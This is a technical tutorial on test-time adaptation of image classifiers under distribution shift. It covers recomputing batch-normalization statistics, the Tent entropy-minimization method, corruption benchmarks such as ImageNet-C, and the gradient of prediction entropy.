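# Adapting classifiers at test time by recomputing normalization statistics and minimizing prediction entropy

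## Distribution shift, normalization layers and prediction entropy

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained machine-learning model, or its outputs, during use, based on the unlabeled inputs it receives. It is mainly meant to handle distribution shift, a difference between those inputs and the training data. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, give everyday examples such as X-ray images or tissue slides from a different scanner, dirt on the camera of an inspection line, and a car driving into a sandstorm. Such shifts can greatly reduce accuracy. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, misclassifies 23.9% of the clean photographs in the ImageNet test, according to Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Schneider and colleagues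 measured an error of 60.8% on copies of the same photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage.

Most research on such losses in accuracy focuses on two ways to reduce them. Both start from a source model (the classifier as trained on labeled source data) and use only target data, the unlabeled inputs that arrive after deployment. One recomputes the means and variances that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. The other adjusts a small set of learned parameters to make predictions more confident, as in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020).

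### From logits to entropy

A classifier with $C$ classes passes an input through a series of layers and ends with $C$ real numbers $z_1,\dots,z_C$, one score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{z_j}}$$

The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the model predicts the class with the largest logit. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Multiplying every logit by a number above one raises the probability of the leading class but does not change which class leads, so a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

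Prediction entropy puts a number on that confidence. It is the Shannon entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\ln p_c,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln C$ when every class has an equal share. Take a classifier with three classes. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.27. Logits of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, with an entropy of 1.09, just under the maximum of $\ln 3\approx1.10$. The ceiling rises with the number of classes, to 2.30 for ten, 4.61 for a hundred and 6.91 for a thousand, so raw entropies from different tasks are not comparable.

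The formula for entropy doesn't use the true label, so entropy can be computed on unlabeled data after deployment. For the same reason, entropy alone cannot show whether a prediction is correct. The first prediction above has an entropy of 0.27 even if the picture shows an object of the third class. How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy is a separate property called calibration.

### Normalization layers

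Between input and logits, a convolutional network produces channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly one learned feature responds at each position in the image. During training the weights of early layers keep changing, and the range of the activations that reach later layers changes with them. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed to hold that range steady. For each channel, a batch-normalization layer takes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the activations over all positions and all images in the current batch, and computes

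$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable.

The layer has two statistics and two parameters per channel. It estimates the normalization statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ by averaging over the data, without labels or an objective. The affine parameters $\gamma$ (scale) and $\beta$ (shift) are learned with the network's other weights by gradient descent on the training loss. Ioffe and Szegedy added them because forcing every channel to have mean zero and variance one could restrict what the network can represent. If $\gamma$ equals the original standard deviation and $\beta$ equals the original mean, the layer undoes the normalization. The affine parameters make up less than 1% of all parameters in the models that Wang and colleagues adapted.

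During training, the mean and variance are estimated from each batch because the weights change at every step. This changes the true statistics over the whole training set, and recomputing them each time would be far too slow. Batch estimates are quick to compute, and the gradient can account for them. Ioffe and Szegedy illustrate what happens when the gradient doesn't account for the statistics, using a layer that adds a learned bias $b$ and then subtracts the mean. If the gradient step ignores the mean's dependence on $b$, it changes $b$, but the subtraction cancels the change and the loss stays the same. Repeated steps then make $b$ grow without limit. In their first experiments, which computed normalization outside the gradient step, the model did diverge.

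If a network still used batch statistics after training, its prediction for one image would depend on the other images in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output to depend only on the input, so they replaced the batch statistics with fixed values averaged over many training batches. Software libraries usually keep a running average for this purpose. With these fixed values, the normalization layer applies the same linear function to every input.

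Stored statistics suit new inputs only if those inputs produce activations with the same mean and variance as the training images did. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the source data, and fog lowers these to 1 and 0.5 by flattening contrast. On the source data, an activation one standard deviation above the mean was 3, which the layer normalized to +1. In fog, the corresponding activation is 1.5, which the layer normalizes to −0.5 using the stored statistics. If $\gamma$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0, and the next step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is 0 instead of 1.

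Other normalization layers avoid the batch altogether. As Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, point out, the main types share one formula and differ in the set of activations over which they average. Write $x_{ncs}$ for the activation of image $n$ in channel $c$ at position $s$, with $N$ images, $D$ channels and $S$ positions. The means are then

$$\mu_c^{\text{batch}}=\frac{1}{NS}\sum_{n,s}x_{ncs},\qquad \mu_n^{\text{layer}}=\frac{1}{DS}\sum_{c,s}x_{ncs},\qquad \mu_{n,g}^{\text{group}}=\frac{G}{DS}\sum_{c\in g,\;s}x_{ncs},$$

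and each variance averages the squared deviations over the same set. Layer normalization, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced, pools all the channels of a single example. Group normalization splits the channels into $G$ groups, 32 by default, and gives each group its own mean and variance; with $G=1$ it coincides with layer normalization. Both keep a learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for each channel.

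Group and layer normalization compute their statistics from a single example, so the computation is the same in training and in use, and a batch of one is enough. Wu and He developed group normalization for training with small batches. When they trained ResNet-50 with 32 images per processor, the ImageNet error was 23.6% with batch normalization, 24.1% with group normalization and 25.3% with layer normalization. With two images per processor, the error rose to 34.7% with batch normalization but stayed at 24.1% with group normalization. A network with group or layer normalization has no stored statistics to go out of date or to recompute during adaptation, but its scale and shift parameters can still be adjusted.

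### Covariate shift and label shift

Fog changes what the inputs look like and leaves their meaning alone: a bus in fog is still a bus. This is covariate shift. In symbols, with $s$ for source and $t$ for target, the distribution of inputs changes, $p_s(x)\neq p_t(x)$, while the relation between input and label holds, $p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x)$. (Ioffe and Szegedy's phrase "internal covariate shift" refers to something else, the movement of activations inside a network during training.)

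Label shift is a change in class frequencies, $p_s(y)\neq p_t(y)$, while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same, $p_s(x\mid y)=p_t(x\mid y)$. For example, a classifier might be trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, then used at a kennel where 90% of the animals are dogs. For a blurry picture that fits either animal equally well, the correct probability of "dog" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so a model that still predicts 0.5 is miscalibrated at the kennel.

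Covariate shift and label shift can occur together, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and also starts treating a different mix of patients. Xiao and Snoek (2024) surveyed more than 400 papers in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* and found that the large majority of methods address covariate shift, and that work on label shift and on combinations of the two came later.

### What an adaptation method has to work with

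Several older techniques also fit a model to new data, and they ask for more. Wang and colleagues sort them by the data and the training objective that each requires:

| Setting | Source data | Target data | Objective in training | Objective during testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | inputs and labels | supervised loss on target | none |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | inputs and labels | inputs | supervised loss on source, plus a loss across source and target | none |
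| Test-time training | inputs and labels | inputs | supervised and self-supervised losses on source | self-supervised loss on target |
| Fully test-time adaptation | none | inputs | left as it was | unsupervised loss on target |

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model and requires labeled target examples. Unsupervised domain adaptation doesn't need target labels, but it needs source and target data at the same time. Test-time training adapts the model during use with an auxiliary task whose labels can be generated automatically, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Developers must include that task in the original training, so the method can't be applied to a model already trained without it.

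Fully test-time adaptation uses only the trained model and the incoming inputs. Wang and colleagues give practical reasons for working without the source data. The model's owner may withhold the data for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit, and reprocessing a large training set while the model is in use may take too much computation. Without labeled examples, however, the method cannot check whether an update helped.

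Surveys use the term "test-time adaptation" differently. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, apply it even to methods that make many passes over a complete target set before predicting anything. Xiao and Snoek treat those methods separately, as source-free domain adaptation. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, place test-time adaptation within a wider category, test-time learning, which also includes memory and personalization where the distribution has not shifted.

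Methods also differ in how long a change lasts. In online adaptation, batches arrive in sequence and the model keeps its changes from one batch to the next. Tent by default predicts first and updates afterwards, so each batch's predictions benefit only from updates made on earlier batches. In offline adaptation, the model first updates on the whole target set, sometimes over several passes, and then predicts on it. Episodic adaptation restores the source model after every input or batch, which keeps bad updates from affecting later predictions but also discards useful ones.

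Published error rates depend on whether adaptation is online or offline. Wang and colleagues adapted a classifier from house-number digits to handwritten digits, and after one pass over the data its error was 12.5% online and 10.0% offline. Offline adaptation has an advantage because even the first prediction draws on the entire test set.

### The corruption benchmarks and their two scales

Most experiments in this field use test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed. ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies 15 algorithmic corruptions:

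- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 test conditions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions and severities to two smaller datasets, which have 10 and 100 classes and 10,000 test images each. Under the rules, researchers should not train on these corruptions, but they can use four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning.

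An image keeps its label when the software corrupts it, so the benchmarks create covariate shift by design and preserve the original class balance. In the standard adaptation procedure, each batch also contains only one corruption at one severity. Schneider and colleagues defend this as realistic for a camera with a dirty lens or a car in a storm, where the disturbance persists from one image to the next. This setup also favors any method that estimates statistics from a batch, and a stream of mixed disturbances would be harder.

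Researchers report results on two easily confused scales. Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the most probable class is wrong, usually averaged over the corruptions. The severities included in the average vary. Wang and colleagues use all five on ImageNet-C but only the highest on the CIFAR sets.

Mean corruption error, or mCE, divides by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E_{c,s}$ is the top-1 error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

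$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the ratio to make errors on corruptions such as fog and brightness comparable, since some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. A model that does worse can score above 100%, as the compact network SqueezeNet does at 104.4%.

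The division also changes the weight of each corruption. Cutting the error by ten percentage points lowers a corruption's score by 20 points if AlexNet misclassified half the images, but by only 11 if it misclassified 90% of them, so no single factor converts mCE into average error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which reports both mCE and the plain average, notes that research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, so the denominators also need care.

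Schneider and colleagues report mCE and top-1 error for the same ResNet-50. Without adaptation, these are 76.7% and 60.8%. Recomputing the statistics on the corrupted images lowers the mCE by 14.5 points, to 62.2%, and the top-1 error by 11.5 points, to 49.3%. The adapted model thus classifies slightly more than half of the corrupted images correctly, even though its mCE is 62.2%.

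## Recomputing batch-normalization statistics on unlabeled test data

Schneider and colleagues argued in 2020 that corruptions such as fog and noise lower accuracy on ImageNet-C mostly by shifting the mean and variance of a network's channels, so that later layers receive values outside their usual range. If so, much of the detail that separates one class from another survives, and the network should recover much of its accuracy once its batch-normalization layers use statistics computed on the corrupted images. This requires no labels and no change to the weights.

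### Adaptive batch normalization

The method is older than the corruption benchmarks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) called it adaptive batch normalization, or AdaBN, in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. They hypothesized that the weights store what a network has learned about the labels, while the normalization statistics store traits specific to the dataset.

A pilot experiment supported the second half of this idea. Li and colleagues took pictures of the same object classes from two collections, the Caltech-256 dataset and Bing image search, and ran them through a network pretrained on ImageNet. For each batch of 64 pictures, they joined the means and variances from one layer into a single vector. A linear classifier could identify the batch's collection from that vector almost perfectly. The two collections formed separate clusters in both shallow and deep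 layers, which suggested that correcting only the output layer would not be enough.

AdaBN runs the target images through the trained network, computes the mean and variance of every channel, and uses these in place of the stored values. It leaves the weights and affine parameters unchanged and requires no tuning.

The gains varied widely with the kind of shift. Office-31 contains pictures in 31 classes from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Average accuracy over the six transfers from one source to another rose only from 75.5% to 76.7%, and three of the six got slightly worse. Cloud detection in satellite images improved far more. Li and colleagues trained a model on images from one satellite and tested it on two others, whose sensors produce different colors, textures and ranges of values. The overlap between predicted and true cloud regions rose from 39.0% to 64.5% on one satellite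 and from 14.5% to 29.7% on the other.

### Blending old and new statistics

A mean computed from a handful of images is unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix the stored source statistics with those of the test batch:

$$w=\frac{n}{n+N},\qquad \bar{\mu}=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar{\sigma}^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2.$$

The weight $w$ of the test batch depends on $n$, the number of images in the batch, and on the pseudo-sample size $N$, the number of images the source statistics count as. With $N=0$ the layer uses only the test batch's statistics, and as $N$ grows without limit, the statistics it uses approach those of the source model.

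Suppose one channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on the source data, a corruption changes these to 2 and 0.25, and the batch statistics match the corrupted values exactly. With $N=16$ and a batch of $n=8$, the source statistics get a weight of two thirds and the batch statistics one third. The blended mean is $\tfrac13\times2\approx0.67$ and the blended variance is $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times0.25=0.75$. The table shows how the layer then normalizes three corrupted activations, one at the corrupted mean and one a standard deviation to either side.

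| Statistics in use | Mean | Variance | 1.5 becomes | 2.0 becomes | 2.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Blend, $N=16$, $n=8$ | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.54 | 2.12 |
| Blend, $N=16$, $n=64$ | 1.60 | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.63 | 1.42 |
| Target only, $N=0$ | 2 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$, and a ReLU follows the normalization. On the source data, the ReLU zeroes every activation below the mean, so a unit in the next layer receives a signal only from images in which the feature is stronger than average. On the corrupted data with source statistics, the unit receives 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, as if the feature were strongly present in nearly every image. With target statistics, it receives 0, 0 and 1, the same values it would receive from the corresponding source images. The blend from eight images corrects only part of the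 shift, so all three activations still pass the ReLU, though at lower values.

The formula averages the two variances and ignores the distance between the two means. Actually pooling 16 source activations with 8 target activations would give a variance of about 1.64, so $N$ corresponds only approximately to a number of extra source images.

In PyTorch, a few lines of code implement the version with $N=0$ by switching only the batch-normalization layers into training mode. Each layer then passes corrected activations to the next, which computes its own statistics from them. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test images first so that each batch mixes the classes. If memory is limited, a running average over the images seen so far comes close to the result for the full test set, even if the images arrive one at a time.

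### How much accuracy the new statistics restore

For their main experiments, Schneider and colleagues took published models and retrained nothing. They divided the 50,000 images for each corruption and severity into batches of $n$, computed the statistics for each batch, and classified the images in it. They chose $N$ on the four corruptions that the benchmark sets aside for tuning. The fall in ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 62.2% came from adapting to all 50,000 images at once. Smaller batches gave these values:

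| Images per batch | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Adapting to a single image lowers the error if the source statistics get most of the weight and raises it sharply if they don't. With 32 images and the best setting, $N=64$, the error is 62.2%, the same as with the full test set. $N$ hardly matters for larger batches. The paper also derives a bound on the estimation error for small $n$.

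Recomputing the statistics lowered mCE for all 25 pretrained architectures in the torchvision library, typically by about ten points. It also adds to the benefit of training with data augmentation. AugMix trains on mixtures of randomly distorted copies of each image. Recomputing the statistics lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix from 65.3% to 51.0%. For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and a second augmentation method, mCE fell from 53.6% to 45.4%, the best result for a ResNet-50 at the time.

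Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently reached much the same result. Recomputing the statistics from 32 random images per corruption and severity raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. They interpreted the statistics as representing an image's style, separate from its content. In a randomly chosen layer, two batches of different clean images had nearly the same statistics, while clean and noisy versions of the same images differed more. Recomputing the statistics also brought the network's features for noisy images closer to those for clean images at all five severities of Gaussian noise, which is more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism than a gain in accuracy.

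Shifted normalization statistics explain much, but not most, of the accuracy lost to image corruption. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet test images correctly, but only 39.2% of ImageNet-C images. Recomputing the statistics raises ImageNet-C accuracy to 50.7%, which recovers 11.5 of the 36.9 points lost, a little under a third. The share is larger on CIFAR-10-C. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, measured 94.8% accuracy on clean images, 72.3% on corrupted ones and 83.6% after AdaBN, so AdaBN recovered about half the loss.

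Schneider and colleagues offer a second line of evidence, a link between error and the size of the change in the statistics. They treat each channel's activations as normally distributed and measure the change with the Wasserstein distance, which for one channel, scaled by the source variance, is

$$\widetilde{W}^2=\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_t-\sigma_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2}.$$

For the channel in the example, this comes to $2^2+0.5^2=4.25$. Averaged over the layers of ResNet-50, the distance rises with top-1 error across the corruptions, and within one family of corruptions, such as noise or blur, the relation is nearly linear. One could therefore roughly estimate a model's error on a new corruption without labels. A line fitted to speckle noise predicted the error on the three other kinds of noise to within 5.8 percentage points on average, and the same procedure was off by about 11 points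 for blur and for weather.

Recomputing the statistics restores accuracy, which is stronger evidence than this correlation that the shift in statistics causes errors. A more severe corruption shifts the statistics further and also destroys more detail, so distance and error would rise together even if the shift did no harm. Indeed, the distance still predicts the error that remains after adaptation.

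### When two moments per channel are enough

Burns and Steinhardt worked out the case in which the repair is exact. Suppose a corruption turns every activation $x$ of a channel into $ax+b$, with $a>0$ and with the same $a$ and $b$ for all images and all positions. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so normalization with the new statistics gives

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

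which is what the clean image would have produced. Their illustration is a channel that responds to green, in a network that has learned to associate green with frogs. If every picture turns greener, a moderately green one is no longer evidence of a frog, and subtracting the new mean takes account of that. Blur, similarly, weakens the response of an edge detector, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation amplifies what is left.

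Schneider and colleagues tested this condition in a control experiment by shuffling ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed all corruptions and severities. The images were the same, but $a$ and $b$ now differed from one image to the next, so no single mean and variance could fit them all. Recomputing the statistics lowered top-1 error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, compared with a drop of 11.5 points on unmixed batches. The method therefore depends on the images in a batch sharing the same disturbance.

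ObjectNet is a natural example of the same difficulty. Its photographs show household objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, so each picture differs from ImageNet in its own way. Recomputing the statistics lowered the error only from 78.2% to 76.0%. The error fell further, from 63.8% to 59.9%, on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes that have more of a common style.

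The images in ImageNet-V2 share no disturbance that new statistics could remove. They are new photographs, collected by imitating the procedure behind ImageNet. Models do worse on them, but Schneider and colleagues got no gain from recomputing the statistics. In Burns and Steinhardt's test, recomputing them lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 60.9%. Burns and Steinhardt attribute this to the random cropping of images during training. Uncropped test images have slightly different statistics, and AdaBN corrects this difference even though it had not hurt the model. When they computed the new statistics on randomly cropped copies, accuracy rose to 63.8%. But random cropping lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.9% to 43.3%, so it isn't a general remedy.

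The failure on ImageNet-A has a different cause. This set consists of unaltered photographs chosen because a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies them, and the error stayed above 99% whatever statistics the network used. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to the features that models have learned to rely on, which rescaling the channels cannot correct.

A shift can also differ between parts of an image. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the border of every image, leaving the central quarter of the area unchanged. Adaptation reduced accuracy on these images from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The black pixels lower the mean of the whole channel, so the layer also adjusts the center of the image, which needed no correction. The border is the same in every image, and the classes and their frequencies are unchanged, so covariate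 shift is not sufficient for the method to work. A skewed mix of classes within a batch can also make the method fail.

### Networks with little to gain

Recomputing the statistics helps only if the change in the inputs alters them. Schneider and colleagues tested two versions of a large network, ResNeXt-101. The version trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6% to 56.7% mCE with new statistics, while the version pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%. For a still larger network with the same pretraining, new statistics raised the mCE from 45.7% to 47.3%. Schneider and colleagues suggest that very large training sets already remove the difference in mean and variance between clean and corrupted images. The remaining errors would then have other causes, and new estimates from a test batch would only add noise.

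Group normalization computes its statistics from each image separately, so one might expect it to absorb a corruption without any adaptation. It does so only in part. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNets of three depths with group normalization and compared their mCE with that of the batch-normalized versions:

| Network | Group normalization | Batch normalization, source statistics | Batch normalization, new statistics |
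|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.4 | 69.3 | 58.0 |

One reason adapted batch normalization can do better than group normalization is that it has a separate mean for each channel. Group normalization pools several channels into one mean, so if a corruption raises one channel and lowers another in the same group, the mean hardly moves and both channels stay shifted. Batch normalization can correct both, but this advantage lasts only as long as the images in a batch share a corruption. On the shuffled version of ImageNet-C, the group-normalized ResNet-50 had an error of 57.3%, against 60.9% for the adapted batch-normalized one. On ObjectNet, the errors were 70.8% and 76.0%.

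### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The experiments of 2020 left open how much one could gain by matching more than the mean and variance. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*. They recorded 101 percentiles of every channel on 10,000 training images. During testing, they replaced each activation with the training value at the same percentile, so an activation at the 30th percentile of the test batch took the value of the 30th percentile in training. This aligns the whole distribution of a channel, including its skew and tails.

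On ImageNet-C at the middle severity, a batch-normalized ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 41.6% with source statistics, 53.1% with a recomputed mean and variance, and 54.4% with all percentiles aligned. Recomputing the first two moments thus added 11.5 points, and aligning the rest of the distribution added another 1.3. Most of the remaining error probably comes from changes that don't show up in any single channel's distribution, such as changes in how channels vary together, or from detail that the corruption has destroyed. The results on defocus blur fit this explanation, since accuracy fell from 38.0% with source statistics to 37.2% with recomputed ones and 35.1% with aligned percentiles.

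In the same experiments, adapted batch normalization did not always beat group normalization on corrupted images. A group-normalized ResNet-50 reached 55.7% without adaptation, ahead of the adapted batch-normalized model. It led by about three points at the mildest severity, and the two were level at the highest. Mehrbod and colleagues used downloaded models, whereas Schneider and colleagues trained their own group-normalized networks, so differences in training may explain why the two studies ranked the methods differently.

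Recomputed statistics still help with image corruption, the kind of shift on which they first worked well. On CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, measured an average gain of 12.17 points from new statistics alone, with small losses in a few mild conditions. More elaborate methods also use recomputed statistics. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) examines methods in which one copy of a model, the teacher, guides the updates of another. In its experiments, overall results were better when the teacher's statistics followed the test data than when they stayed at their source values. Outside vision, *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) blends source and target statistics to recognize hand gestures from the electrical activity of muscles, treating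 each recording session as a new target.

The most detailed recent evidence concerns models that must keep working under old conditions while they adapt to new ones. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) trained ResNets on one labeled domain after another. Before training on each new domain, the network could adapt to unlabeled images from it. Across six benchmarks, with no stored images from earlier domains, this adaptation raised accuracy on the upcoming domain from 30.4% to 56.4%. The 56.4% is a median over as many as 18 adaptation methods, many of which also change the network's parameters. Accuracy on the domain the network had just learned fell by 27.5 points.

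Nearly all of that loss came from the statistics. The loss shrank to 0.6 points when each test batch held images from one domain and was normalized with its own mean and variance. In practice test images aren't sorted by domain, so Li Combeau and colleagues store separate statistics for each domain and estimate which set to use from an image's colors and early features. Combined with the adaptation methods, this raised average accuracy over all domains by 10.9 points on corruptions but by only 2.2 points on DomainNet, where the domains differ in artistic style. The gain was half a point or less where the domains differed in the objects shown. About half of the overall improvement on ResNets remained when they left out the adaptation methods and relied mainly on the separate statistics.

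None of this applies directly to vision transformers, because their layer normalization stores no statistics. But aligning percentiles doesn't require batch normalization, and it raised a vision transformer's accuracy on the same middle-severity images from 60.0% to 63.8%.

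## Minimizing prediction entropy over scale and shift parameters

Recomputing the statistics leaves a normalization layer's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ at their trained values, which may no longer suit the target images. Tent, short for "test entropy", adjusts these parameters too. It has no labels, so it changes them to make the model's predictions more confident. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, describe this objective as the foundation of most later work on models that keep adapting as conditions change.

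### One batch, step by step

Tent works with any trained classifier that outputs probabilities and allows gradients. Before the first batch, it discards the stored source means and variances and gives an optimizer the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ of every normalization layer. All other weights stay fixed. For each batch of $B$ images, Tent then does the following:

1. It runs the images through the network. Each normalization layer computes its mean and variance from the current batch.
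2. It returns the resulting predictions.
3. It computes their mean entropy, $L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)$.
4. It takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$: $\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,\partial L/\partial\gamma$ and $\beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\,\partial L/\partial\beta$.
5. It keeps the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and moves on to the next batch.

Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025 on ImageNet, and batches of 128 with a rate of 0.001 on the smaller datasets.

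Tent computes the entropy from the model's predictions on a batch, so the updated $\gamma$ and $\beta$ affect only later batches unless the same images pass through the network again. Tent skips this second pass by default to save computation. Its predictions on the first batch are therefore identical to those from recomputing the normalization statistics alone.

Wang and colleagues had two reasons for changing so few parameters. Without the source data, the weights are the only record of what the model has learned, and large changes could destroy it. Optimizing millions of weights on a few unlabeled images is also unstable and slow. *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (Bhardwaj, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2022) tested three networks in which $\gamma$ and $\beta$ made up only 0.07% to 0.37% of all parameters.

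Minimizing entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most likely. Tent avoids this by minimizing the average entropy over a batch, using the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for every image. An update that sharpens one prediction also changes the others, so it has to be chosen for the whole batch.

A two-class example shows the extent of this protection. Let $d$ be the difference between the two logits, and suppose $d$ is 2 for one image and −1 for another, so the model puts them in different classes. Adding the same small amount to both differences lowers the first image's entropy at a rate of 0.210 and raises the second's at a rate of 0.197, so the effects nearly cancel. However, multiplying both differences by a number above one lowers both entropies without changing either predicted class. A model can also lower every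 entropy by assigning all images to one class, which is an example of collapse.

### The gradient of the entropy

The derivative of the entropy with respect to a logit $z_k$ shows which predictions a step strengthens. For the softmax, $\partial p_c/\partial z_k=p_c(\delta_{ck}-p_k)$, where $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 if $c=k$ and 0 otherwise. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-\sum_{c}(\ln p_c+1)\,p_c(\delta_{ck}-p_k)=-p_k(\ln p_k+1)+p_k\sum_c p_c(\ln p_c+1).$$

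The last sum equals $1-H$, because the probabilities add up to one and $\sum_c p_c\ln p_c=-H$. This leaves

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-p_k(\ln p_k+H).$$

Take a prediction of $p=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$. Its entropy is about 0.898, and the three derivatives are

$$-0.6\,(-0.511+0.898)\approx-0.232,\qquad -0.3\,(-1.204+0.898)\approx+0.092,\qquad -0.1\,(-2.303+0.898)\approx+0.140.$$

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. A step of size 1 taken directly on the logits would change the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08 and lower the entropy to 0.81.

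The formula implies that descent raises a logit whenever its class has probability above $e^{-H}$, which is about 0.41 here. More than one class can exceed this threshold. For $p=(0.45,\,0.40,\,0.15)$, the threshold is 0.36, so descent raises the first two logits, the first one faster, and lowers the third.

Completely undecided and completely certain predictions contribute nothing to the step because their gradient is zero. If all $C$ classes are equally likely, then $\ln p_k=-\ln C$ and $H=\ln C$, so the terms in the bracket cancel. If one class has all the probability, then $H$ is zero, $\ln p_k$ is zero for that class, and both $p_k$ and $p_k\ln p_k$ go to zero for every other class. With two classes, the gradient is largest when the leading class has a probability of about 0.82.

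Tent doesn't change the logits directly. Backpropagation carries these derivatives back through the network to the output $y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta$ of each normalization layer. For each channel,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma}=\sum\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\hat{x},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}=\sum\frac{\partial L}{\partial y},$$

where the sums run over all images in the batch and all positions in the channel. If raising a channel's activations would make most predictions in the batch more confident, the step increases $\beta$ for that channel.

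### Pseudo-labels and recomputed statistics

Hard pseudo-labeling also trains a model on its own predictions. It treats the leading class as the true label and minimizes the usual classification loss, cross-entropy. The derivative of that loss is $p_k-1$ for the leading class and $p_k$ for every other class. The two objectives weight predictions very differently:

| Prediction | Gradient of entropy | Gradient with a hard pseudo-label |
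|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.007, +0.003, +0.003 | −0.66, +0.33, +0.33 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.232, +0.092, +0.140 | −0.40, +0.30, +0.10 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.090, +0.045, +0.045 | −0.02, +0.01, +0.01 |

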